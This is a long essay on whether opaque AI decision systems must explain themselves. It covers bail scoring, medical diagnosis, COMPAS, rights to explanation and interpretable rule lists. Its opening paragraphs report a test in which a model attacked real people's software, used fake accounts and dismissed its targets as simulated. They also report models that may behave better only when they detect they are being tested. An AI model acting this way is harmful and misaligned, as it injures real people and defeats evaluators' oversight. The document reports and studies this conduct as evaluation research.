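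The same uncertainty came up after a security incident in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during an AI Security Institute test. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training, or from the newer models detecting when they are being tested, which would give people outside the test little reassurance.

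A model's internals may show whether awareness of a test affected a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of such awareness in 43% of transcripts from its audits of Mythos 5.2. The post complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the audits.

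### People disagree about values

Understanding a system doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviews 172 research papers on fitting AI to human values. It describes values as abstract, so developers have to interpret them for each use and may do so inconsistently. It also notes that different groups make conflicting demands. Two judges could understand the same points table perfectly and still disagree about whether age belongs in it. In sentencing, they might disagree about what punishment is for.

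An explanation can show people what they disagree about. If one judge would detain a defendant with a 60% chance of missing court and another would release him, an explanation may show that they agree about the 60% but differ over how bad a wrongful detention is. More data won't resolve that disagreement, but a legislature could. The explanation won't help them settle it unless someone has the authority to decide the question and to change the tool afterwards.

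Matching human values also raises the question of whose values a system should follow. In the kidney survey, participants imagined being the administrator, and the human-like system reasoned as they would. A patient on the waiting list might want something different. A system that matches its user's reasoning perfectly may therefore impose that person's preferences on everyone else.

### Familiar reasons can be poor ones

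People may also approve a reason because it sounds right. Suppose the bail tool added 2 points for having no job. Many judges would find that sensible and might never ask whether unemployed defendants in their county miss more hearings. Those defendants might miss fewer, since they don't have to ask an employer for the morning off.

Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which dermatologists trusted an AI system for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped with their own. That trust is reasonable if the dermatologists are right, but if they and the system share a mistake, the overlap makes it harder to notice. They also cite research in which users forgave a system's errors more readily when they believed it followed sound and well-meant principles. Keswani and colleagues accept that unfamiliar reasoning can catch errors people miss, so insisting on familiar reasoning can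 let those errors through.

People's stated reasons may not even be the ones behind their own decisions. The same paper describes a hypothetical hiring manager who says she values applicants from varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. An AI system trained on her choices would learn to favour those universities, but she would approve of an explanation that mentioned varied backgrounds. The researchers suggest showing her the conflict and asking whether she wants to change the model or her decisions.

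In the July 2026 incident, the model's reasoning contained an excuse of this kind. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, part of the test. The model's grounds for believing this were invalid, though it would have been a good reason if true. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as a simulation.

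## The case that explanations are needed to keep people in control of decisions

The judge may accept that the bail tool is accurate and that its points are fair, yet still feel that she is no longer making the decision. The young man may agree with her about the tool but complain that nobody told him a missed hearing could help put him in jail. Both complaints are about control, and people often treat them as the same, but they need separate arguments. The judge has the power to decide and wants to be able to use it. The young man, who lacks that power, wants to know the rules so that he can plan around them and defend himself under them.

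### Giving the decision-maker a real choice

If the judge's screen shows only a flag, the law still allows her to follow it or ignore it, but she has no reason to do one rather than the other. She may think that 21-year-olds are unreliable and hold the defendant's age against him, without realising that the tool has already added 2 points for it. Or his mother may promise to drive him to court, and the judge won't know whether the score already accounts for transport. With the points table, she can see that the score includes age but not transport, so she can avoid counting his age twice and give the promise some weight.

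She lacks what philosophers call meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it refers to the control that human operators keep over how an algorithm uses the weapons. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, reports that the philosopher Scott Robbins extended it to algorithmic decisions in general. In Robbins's version, people have meaningful control if they can "accept, disregard, challenge or overrule" what the algorithm decides.

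Control matters partly because someone has to answer for the decision. Cheon imagines a doctor who uses software that diagnoses skin cancer without giving a reason, and who doesn't know when to rely on it. If she passes the diagnosis on to her patient, she can hardly take responsibility for it. Télécom Paris' *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* (2022) argues that an explanation lets people justify what they do, that being able to justify it makes them responsible, and that responsibility gives them meaningful control. The last step seems backwards, since we normally hold people responsible because they had control. It makes more sense if control includes having a person who can give reasons for the decision.

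Without such a person, officials can blame the system, which nobody can question. Buijsman notes that philosophers disagree about whether anyone really escapes responsibility in these cases.

But people can control some things without knowing how they work. Cheon gives the example of a pill whose mechanism is unknown. Doctors don't need an explanation of the mechanism if trials have shown that the pill is safe and effective and they know when to prescribe it and when not to. Likewise, a judge might keep control of her decisions if she knew which kinds of defendant the tool tends to get wrong. She needs grounds for overruling it, and an explanation of each output is only one way to get them.

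The argument also depends on the tool making mistakes. If it were always right about whom to release, the judge would do harm every time she overruled it. The only remaining reason to give her control would be that a person should be accountable for jailing someone.

### Planning and self-defence

The case for giving explanations to the person a decision affects holds up better when the system is accurate. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, introduces it with Josef K., from Kafka's novel *The Trial*. He is arrested and dies a year later without learning the charge or the rules of the court. In a real example, Washington, D.C., began evaluating its teachers in 2009 with IMPACT, a complex model whose details were private. Teachers who lost their jobs because of it could not find anyone to tell them why.

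Vredenburgh says that Josef K. and the teachers lacked "informed self-advocacy", which is people's ability to put their interests to those who make the rules, plan their behaviour to meet those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

Vredenburgh's argument for a right to explanation treats rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't burden anyone too much. Vredenburgh argues that informed self-advocacy is an important interest wherever people cannot avoid an institution whose officials have power over them. Punishment, for instance, is legitimate only if people had a chance to learn the rules and obey them. Opaque systems threaten this interest. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to explanations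 because explanations protect the interest better than other information does, without imposing too great a burden.

Vredenburgh argues that other information can't replace explanations, based on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 without getting any. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they couldn't have worked out from a "red" score alone whether anyone had wronged them. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know the rule and the reasons for using it. To plan, they need to know what generally leads to a good result under that rule.

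To challenge a decision, people don't usually need to know how the system handled their own file. An Australian government system, widely known as Robodebt, averaged each person's yearly income across the year to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. A fruit picker who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which she had rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could show that their debt notices were wrong.

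If a system never made a mistake, holding it to account would matter less, though people would still want some way to know that it made none. Being able to argue about the points and plan around them would matter as much as before, because a court can apply a points table perfectly to people who had no chance to do either. Planning helps more with some inputs than others. If the young man had known that a missed hearing was worth 2 points, he might have caught an earlier bus, but he could have done nothing about being 21.

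### A system that always chooses well

Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, tests the planning argument on an imaginary system called GOV-1, which selects people for every government job from a questionnaire. No human team or other software would choose better candidates. Rejected applicants can ask for a review by other means, and the government takes responsibility for any errors. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers, so a student who wants a government job can't tell whether to take an extra maths course or stay in the student union, or how much time she can spare for her friends or for learning the sitar.

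Vaassen calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she can't grasp what causes its outputs. Autonomy, on this account, is the ability to shape one's life by pursuing one's own goals through deliberate action. When a decision could change the course of someone's life, she can exercise that ability only if she knows what affects the decision. An opaque system therefore reduces her autonomy even if it is reliable, fair and open to challenge. It also makes her less responsible for the result, because she had no dependable way to achieve what she intended.

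This argument holds even if the system's outcomes are perfect. It also requires less than a full account of the system. Learning that her application had activated node 64879508 wouldn't help the student. She needs to know patterns that hold for most applicants, such as a degree being almost essential, and researchers can look for these by changing the inputs and recording the outputs. Vaassen adds that a human selection committee that kept its criteria secret would wrong her in the same way, so the argument doesn't hold software to a higher standard than people.

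Vaassen accepts that publishing the criteria has drawbacks. If GOV-1 favoured graduates of expensive private universities, publicity would mostly help families who could afford them. If it favoured members of debating clubs, students who knew this might join only to improve their chances. Membership would then become a worse sign of ability, and GOV-1 would choose less well. Lara Sánchez (2025), in *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, agrees that opacity erodes autonomy but argues that institutions can sometimes justify leaving a decision unexplained.

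Vredenburgh proposes telling people what causes the result the institution really wants. A lender would explain what helps borrowers repay, rather than which signs of reliability earn points. This gives applicants less reason to collect meaningless signs. But such an explanation is partly advice about borrowing, and an applicant who follows it may still not know what the lender's system counted.

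### Explanations that the powerful owe the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, focuses more on the public than on the applicant. For Lazar, people have power when they can shape what others can do, expect or believe and the others can't do the same to them. Software lets a few people have this power over many others. The head of the company behind COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used in American courts, could influence bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different idea of fairness. Before such tools, only legislatures and courts could influence bail decisions on that scale.

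Lazar's first premise is that power over others always conflicts, at least on its face, with individual liberty, with equality and with a community's ability to govern itself. To meet that objection, those who govern must pursue good ends, follow proper procedures and have authority from the people they govern. The next premise is that the last two conditions can't be met unless people can check that they are. People can't hold an official to limits when they can't see whether he has crossed them, and they can't properly authorise something they know nothing about. Since checking requires explanations, Lazar concludes that those who govern with opaque systems owe the political community explanations that a reasonably competent citizen could use.

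The example of an imaginary town shows why authority has to be public. The residents use a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random. It notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one constable orders a passer-by to pick up rubbish that she didn't drop. He can't show that he is a constable, so she has no more reason to obey him than to obey any other stranger. In Lazar's view, the town has failed to give him authority.

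Good results don't remove the objection. Lazar argues that people have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator because he is a dictator. But he allows that a valuable enough goal could justify illegitimate power if there were no better way to reach it, though the arrangement would still be wrong in some way.

Lazar mostly has in mind explanations of whole systems. Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data its developers used, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether a tiny change in the input would reverse the result. They also need to know which people made the important choices and who authorised them. None of this requires a detailed account of a neural network's internals. If publishing this information would help people cheat, elected representatives could examine the system in private.

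A legislature could therefore satisfy much of Lazar's demand without telling the young man anything about his own case. That makes the argument a poor basis for an individual right to an explanation, though it is compatible with one. Buijsman, who discusses all three arguments together, thinks publishing a system's goals, performance and biases would partly meet them. People could then object to the system as a whole but would still struggle to challenge the reasoning behind a particular decision.

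### What affected people say they want to know

These arguments assume that people want explanations so they can plan, defend themselves and check on the powerful. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied what people with little technical knowledge ask. They interviewed 24 people recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex that mainly housed retirees. Each participant considered one system, either an employment predictor or a health wristband for elderly care, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. Participants could question a researcher in two 15-minute periods, with a list of sample questions in the second.

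Participants asked about the data, the technical details, how people would use the system and the setting it would operate in. Those who saw serious risks wanted to know what the institution intended by using it, while those who saw few risks were more interested in how it worked. This fits Vredenburgh's view that people need the reasons for a rule as well as the rule. However, the participants were deciding whether to adopt a system, and someone who has just been refused may ask different questions.

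The explanations made participants more confident, but many had trouble finding the information they needed or judging how well they understood it. Some tried to rely on someone else to understand it for them. People in that position may feel in control without being able to do much.

*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports on five workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers worked mainly for Google and the market research company Ipsos. Participants discussed stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and law enforcement, and chose between imaginary systems that were more accurate and ones that offered an explanation, an appeal or human oversight.

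The workshop participants saw AI as good at mechanical tasks but rigid and largely incapable of moral judgment. They wanted what the researchers call "negotiability", meaning room to go beyond the formal criteria and work around the system when it doesn't fit someone's circumstances. The workshops took place in late 2019, and people may now think AI capable of more. But the wish for flexibility counts against equating control with explanation, because a clerk can explain a rigid rule perfectly and still refuse to make an exception.

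People's preferences also vary with the kind of decision. Woodruff and colleagues cite earlier British research in which members of the public valued accuracy over explanations in healthcare, but not in the other situations they considered.

### Whether an explanation gives anyone control

Robbins doubts that explanations help the people subject to a decision at all. A bank may tell a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income, but unless she knows something about lending, she can't judge whether that was a good reason to refuse her. Robbins would therefore give the explanation to the bank officer. Cheon replies that an explanation can be necessary without being sufficient. The applicant needs background knowledge as well, but that knowledge is little use to her if she doesn't know why the bank refused.

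Vredenburgh proposes giving people free experts and advocates. When Indiana tried out automated welfare decisions, claimants received notices that said "failure to cooperate". Previously, they could phone a caseworker to find out which form or signature was missing, but under the automated system they had nobody to call. An adviser who sees many such notices can also spot patterns of unfairness that no single claimant could detect. Vredenburgh suggests that an AI system could be the adviser for less serious decisions.

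This is a good answer, but people are then asking for both an explanation and somebody to help them use it, which costs more. Vredenburgh's estimate of the cost also assumes developers can cheaply produce a simple and sufficiently accurate account of a complex model, but Buijsman thinks current methods usually can't explain such models properly.

Understanding a decision also doesn't give anyone the power to change it. If the young man learned that the court had counted another man's missed date against him but had nowhere to appeal, he would know how the court had wronged him but couldn't get the decision changed. Vredenburgh accepts this and treats explanation as one of a set of rights that includes appeals. People who can appeal but don't know how the court decided may not know whether they should. Whether the explanations now available help people win appeals is a separate question.

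Explanations can also influence what people do. A bank that names three things an applicant could change has some influence over which one she attempts. If the explanation is misleading, she may rearrange her life around it and have less control than if the bank had told her nothing. Vaassen warns against offering everyone the single change that a program calculates to be smallest, because one person may find it easier to earn more and another to move house. It is better to describe several options and let people choose. Since the bank still chooses which options to mention, someone independent needs to check the list.

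Because of such problems, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people lack this right in most cases, at least for most kinds of explanation. They consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh partly agrees. She accepts that some explanations would be too burdensome to provide, and that where few routes lead to a good job, opening more routes may help people more than explaining the existing ones.

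### Trust or autonomy

These disagreements stem from a dispute about what explanations are for. Many writers on AI ethics use "explicability" for the principle that people should be able to understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it. On the trust view, institutions should follow this principle so that the people subject to decisions have good reason to trust the system. On the autonomy view, which Robbins holds, the principle's purpose is to keep decision-makers in control.

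The trust view is about whether a system deserves trust, since a bank might use soothing explanations to win trust for a bad one. Cheon borrows the idea that a trustworthy person is competent and also treats other people's reliance on her as a reason to act. Software can be competent, but it can't care that someone is relying on it. Cheon therefore applies this standard to the whole arrangement, including the developers, testers and officials. The public expects fair treatment from them as well as correct results, and it is hard to tell whether an opaque system has treated anyone fairly.

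Cheon concludes that each view is right about a different group of people. Decision-subjects need explanations to know whether their trust is deserved, and decision-makers need them to stay in control. Other duties can outweigh the duty to explain, for example when an emergency leaves no time or when a more accurate diagnosis would save a patient from serious harm.

This division is slightly too simple, because the people affected by decisions also have autonomy to protect. The student in Vaassen's example has every reason to trust GOV-1 but still can't plan her career. Vaassen observes that a review of more than 100 texts on explainable AI found 28 aims, and that none was to help affected people influence their own results. If an independent inspector certified the bail tool as accurate and fair, the young man would have good reason to trust it, but he still wouldn't know that missing a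 hearing adds 2 points to his score.

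## The case that tested accuracy is enough

Some philosophers argue that if careful testing shows a system gets more cases right than the alternatives, an institution may use it for serious decisions even though nobody can say why it produces a particular output. They would welcome an explanation but wouldn't give up accuracy to get one. They developed the argument mainly for medicine, where people already rely on many things they can't explain.

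### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Buijsman counts the philosopher Alex John London among the main defenders of this view. In 2019, London argued that critics of opaque systems expect doctors to explain their treatments the way an engineer explains why a bridge will bear its load. Doctors often can't. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) add the example of paracetamol, which people trust because it went through trials and because they trust the agencies that judged the results.

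London also thinks a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Patients would have been better off if doctors had asked for evidence that the operation worked better than less extensive ones, and worried less about why it should work.

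London, who reads the asthma case differently from Caruana, argues that the prediction was sound and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. London would approve each system for a specific task, and only after testing it on that task, much as regulators approve a drug for specific conditions. This is sound advice, but someone has to notice that making the prediction and deciding who needs care are different tasks. Caruana's colleagues noticed because they could read the rule. A trial of the model's advice might also have revealed the problem, but at some risk to the asthma patients sent home on that advice.

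### The cost in errors

London argues from the duty to prevent harm to patients. Suppose a hospital can choose between an opaque model that is right in 92% of cases and a readable one that is right in 88%. If it picks the readable model so that its doctors can follow the reasoning, it accepts 40 more errors per 1,000 patients. In a passage Buijsman quotes, London warns of "harms to patients whose diseases go undiagnosed" and of needless tests for others.

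The calculation assumes that readable models are less accurate, which many researchers dispute. It also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose an opaque bail tool makes 80 errors and a readable one makes 120, and the court thinks a wrongful detention is four times as bad as a wrongful release. If the opaque tool's errors are all wrongful detentions, they do 80 × 4 = 320 units of harm. If the readable tool's errors are half of each kind, they do 60 × 4 + 60 × 1 = 300. A court that cared only about results should choose the readable tool, despite its extra errors. London could accept this, because testers can weight each error by its harm before adding them up.

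Insisting on explanations may do more harm as AI improves. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study that the company published in *Science* that month. The company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could consult reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. At those rates, a hospital that refused to use the system on 100 of the very hard cases would get 47 more of them wrong. However, the study compared the system with doctors, so it doesn't show how well a readable system, or a doctor working with the opaque one, would have done.

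### What makes a system reliable

An accuracy score may be a fluke, so defenders of this view need to say when people are entitled to rely on one. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with a theory called computational reliabilism. Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how eyes work. In the same way, Durán and Jongsma argue, a program's reliability can justify hospital staff in believing that it has calculated the right dose of chemotherapy.

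They distinguish reliability from luck. Imagine two programs that have each recommended the right dose for ten patients, one because it is reliable and the other by chance. Their records are identical, but staff should expect different things from them:

P(next doses right | reliable program) > P(next doses right | earlier doses right by luck)

Staff therefore need evidence besides the record. Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. The first is verification and validation, which means comparing a program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, in which researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only a poor simplification in it. The other two are the history of successes and failures in building and running such systems, and what experts in the field think.

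Meeting this standard takes more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a technical test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning in general and calls it externalist, because the grounds for trusting an output lie outside the algorithm's functions and variables. Durán and Jongsma give a reason for looking outside. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether to trust an opaque model for diagnosing skin cancer, and a second program produces a heat map of the parts of the mole that supposedly mattered. The doctor now needs a reason to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque. Adding a third program to explain the second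 would raise the same problem, so at some point she has to rely on evidence that one of them works. This is a strong objection to post hoc explanations, but it has little force against a model like the bail tool, because the points table is the model itself.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, question the comparison with aspirin. Aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new data. Even an algorithm that stays the same can become unreliable when the world changes. They imagine a model that has learned to flag patients from a postcode with a toxic factory as likely to have severe cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep recommending surgery those patients don't need. The mistake is hard to see, because a patient who had a harmless tumour removed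 looks like one saved by surgery. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it. A doctor who could see that the model used the postcode might at least ask about the factory.

In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) reply to several critics that their own list of signs can be extended and that trust comes in degrees. That makes the theory more flexible but harder to use, since a hospital still has to decide how much evidence is enough. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) propose a version for regulators that would require tests before and after a system goes into use, independent auditors, and legal liability for failures. Repeated testing partly answers the worry about the factory. They would still make developers provide explanations where the cost is reasonable, and they warn against using good test results as an excuse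 for keeping systems opaque.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that a reliable system can give a doctor good reason to believe something, but that this doesn't determine what she should do about it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two doctors accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe, but one gives antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. If the system recommended antibiotics, it would have made that choice for them. Véliz and colleagues point out that an opaque recommendation can hide such judgments. A patient offered chemotherapy might not be able to tell whether the system had put a longer life ahead of less pain.

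### Krishnan's replies to three problems

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that people usually want to understand an algorithm in order to achieve another goal, and that they should look for the best way to achieve it. She considers three problems that explanations are supposed to solve.

The justification problem is that a decision-maker needs some reason to believe the output. Krishnan, like Durán and Jongsma, answers that a reliable process supplies one. She doubts that a description of a network's workings would. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparing such a description to being told how a person's neurons are firing after asking why they gave an answer. The description might be accurate and still give the listener no reason to agree.

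Krishnan says auditors can find bias by comparing results between groups. If a bail tool wrongly flags 30% of one group and 15% of another, they can discover this without knowing its internal rules, and developers can use correction methods that don't require an explanation either. But the figures may not show what caused the gap. Babic and colleagues imagine a clinic that treats the sickest flu patients first and finds that it turns away Black patients four times as often as white ones. The white patients may be sicker, or the clinic may be failing to recognise illness in Black patients. The refusal rates would be the same in both cases, but only the second would be a reason to doubt the clinic's method. The clinic could find out which is true by examining patients in another way, so Krishnan may be right that it doesn't need to understand the algorithm, but it does need more evidence than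 the refusal rates. Group averages also can't tell a person who suspects discrimination whether it happened in her own case.

The reconciliation problem arises when a person and a system disagree. Krishnan suggests that the person only needs to know which features the system used. This would help the judge who knew of the mother's promise to drive her son to court, since she would see that the tool had left out transport. It would help less if the tool had used the same facts as she did and produced a different conclusion. Buijsman is also sceptical of Krishnan's suggestion, because people in experiments did little or no better even when they could see how much each feature counted.

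### Whether people are any easier to understand

Many defenders of opaque systems say critics apply a double standard. Doctors can't fully explain their own judgments, and they use MRI scanners whose workings they don't understand, yet hospitals still hold them responsible for the results. Durán and Jongsma cite the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who reject the assumption that medical AI must be more transparent than the people it assists. London adds that software is easier to test than a clinician. A hospital can run the same thousand scans through a program every month to measure whether it is improving, but no doctor would agree to be tested that way.

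The legal scholar Vincent Chiao has applied the comparison to sentencing, arguing that anyone who objects to an opaque algorithm should ask whether a judge is any less opaque. A judge may write that a sentence reflects the gravity of the offence when it owes more to her years as a prosecutor, and she may not realise this. Babic and colleagues observe that American appeal courts usually assess only the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, even if they suspect that something else influenced her, though evidence of a bribe would be an exception. Babic and colleagues conclude that people are owed a justification rather than an explanation, and can trust a reliable model without understanding it if its results are justifiable.

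Buijsman replies that people's accounts of their decisions are useful even when imperfect, because others can assess them. A judge's stated reasons are public commitments. If she writes that she shortened a sentence because the defendant was only 21, then even if that wasn't her real reason, an appeal court can check his age and decide whether the law lets it count. The next 21-year-old can also ask for the same reduction, and if the judge refuses, she has to find a relevant difference between the two cases.

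A post hoc explanation of an opaque model doesn't create this kind of commitment. Babic and colleagues point out that the simple formula LIME fits to one loan applicant's case would be different for another applicant, just as a straight line can touch a curve at one point without following the rest of it. The second applicant therefore can't complain that the bank didn't follow the formula it gave the first.

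This reply shows that someone should give reasons and stick to them, but not that the reasons must come from the model. A judge could consult an opaque tool and then write her own reasons, as long as they were strong enough to support the decision without it. But if she chose detention over release because of the tool's flag, and she can't say what is behind the flag, she can't honestly explain her decision. The double-standard argument is also limited, because if judges are hard to understand, that may be a reason to demand more of judges as well as less of software.

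### The accuracy of the final decision

In his main objection, Buijsman grants that only results matter. Testers measure how often the system is right, but in most serious decisions a person sees the output and then decides, so that person's accuracy is what counts. A more accurate system may not lead to better decisions. In one experiment he cites, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time.

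A simple formula shows how this can happen:

D = f × m + (1 − f) × h

Here m is the model's accuracy, h is the accuracy of people working alone, and f is the share of cases in which they follow the model instead of deciding for themselves. D is the accuracy of the final decisions. Take the two models from before, one opaque and right 92% of the time, the other readable and right 88% of the time, and suppose that people alone are right 80% of the time. They are wary of the opaque model and follow it in 60% of cases, but they follow the readable one in 90%:

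Opaque: 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.872

Readable: 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.872

Both arrangements reach 87.2% accuracy, so the 40 extra errors disappear. If people followed the opaque model in only half of cases, the readable one would do better. If they followed both in 90% of cases, the opaque model would lead to 90.8% accuracy and would again be clearly ahead.

These invented figures assume that people are as likely to follow the model when it is wrong as when it is right, and that they are still right in 80% of the cases they decide themselves. Out of 1,000 cases, people using the readable model decide 100 themselves, and under the first assumption the model is wrong in only 12 of those. If its explanations helped people spot bad outputs, the model might instead be wrong in 60 of the 100. People would then follow it into 60 errors in the other 900 cases and make 20 of their own, for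 a total of 80, the same number the opaque model would make with no person involved. But explanations might also make bad outputs more convincing. If the model were right in all 100 cases that people decided themselves, they would follow it into all 120 of its errors and add 20, for an accuracy of 86%.

A defender of opaque systems could answer that staff make the decisions less accurate. On its own, the opaque model would be right 92% of the time, so the hospital should train its staff to trust it more or let it decide alone. But staff who follow a system every time can't catch its mistakes, and Durán and Jongsma themselves say that doctors shouldn't follow recommendations blindly. Letting the system decide alone would avoid this problem, but the law often requires human oversight for high-risk uses.

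Buijsman adds that institutions correct some of their errors after the decision. If appeals overturned a third of the readable model's 120 errors, 80 would remain, the same number as the opaque model makes. This assumes that nobody corrected any of the opaque model's errors and that no appeal overturned a correct decision. An applicant might still challenge an opaque system by proposing a different rule and asking the institution to show that its own works better overall. Buijsman thinks this would be hard in practice, because nobody knows exactly where an opaque system's cutoffs are.

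He accepts that his argument depends on the facts. If an opaque system still produces better decisions after accounting for the problems of reliance and correction, people who care only about results have no reason to reject it.

### Where correctness can be checked without understanding

In mathematics, people can establish that an answer is correct without understanding how anyone reached it. An AI system or a mathematician writes a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. If every step passes, the theorem is proved, even if the proof is too long or too strange for anyone to follow. People still have to read the theorem to make sure it says what they meant and trust the checker, but they don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

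Such a check applies to the particular proof, while an accuracy figure describes a large number of past cases. Doctors can sometimes check the particular case too, for instance with a biopsy. Bail courts can check less, because they learn whether released defendants return to court but not whether detained defendants would have returned.

Sentencing has no such checker, and often no later event can show whether a sentence was right. Developers could measure how often a system agrees with past judges, but it would then score well by repeating their mistakes. They could test whether it predicts reoffending, but the right sentence also depends on how serious the crime was and on the purpose of punishment, which experts disagree about. A defendant who thinks three years is too long for a burglary can't point to a test result that proves it. He has to argue with the reasons for the sentence, so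 he needs to be told what they are.

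## The case for changing the model or its role instead of explaining it

A court owes a defendant reasons for his sentence. Instead of explaining an opaque system, it could use a model that people can read, or limit the system to a role in which a person still supplies the reasons. Those who favour such changes accept that people need to check decisions, compare them with their values and stay in control, but doubt that an explanation produced afterwards by a separate method lets anyone do this.

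### Replacing the opaque model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. A post hoc explanation is a second model that imitates the first, and it must be wrong about some cases, because if it always matched the first, the institution could use it instead. With an interpretable model, people can read the calculation that produces the decision.

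Rudin's main example is the risk assessment tool COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. She compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS found in records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for any man aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. A reader can see at once that the first rule covers a 20-year-old man with no criminal record, and may object to it.

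CORELS keeps its lists short by treating each extra rule as a cost. It looks for the list f with the lowest value of

e(f) + λ × s(f)

Here e(f) is the share of past cases the list gets wrong, s(f) is the number of rules, and λ is the accuracy the designers would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01. A three-rule list that gets 34% of cases wrong has a total of 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A four-rule list that gets 33.5% wrong has a total of 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375. CORELS would choose the three-rule list because its total is lower.

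*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that rule lists from CORELS were right in 66.5% of cases on average and COMPAS in 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between the ten test samples. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that a formula with only two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with its 137. Those two were the defendant's age and number of prior convictions (Dartmouth, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers*, 2018).

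Short models also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk gets each entry wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. With three entries it is about 3%. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail.

A judge can also combine a readable model with what she knows from other sources. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't realise this. A points table can print the probabilities that the invented bail tool left out. Rudin reproduces one for arrest within three years of release, in which 1 point means a 50.0% risk and 2 points mean 73.1%. A judge with a 60% threshold could see that it falls between 1 and 2 points.

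### What a readable model costs in accuracy

The comparison with COMPAS suggests that its secrecy and 130 questions gave the courts no extra accuracy. It doesn't show that a readable model can match the best complex one, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could read its formula if the company published it.

Two inputs may not be enough either. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the Broward data and reached 68% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS. For people in two other states, they added ten facts, such as employment and drug use, to the original five. This hardly improved the formula's accuracy at predicting who would reoffend, but made it better at ranking people by risk. The formula was still a logistic regression, which people can read, so the result is a reason to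 collect more information, not to use an opaque model.

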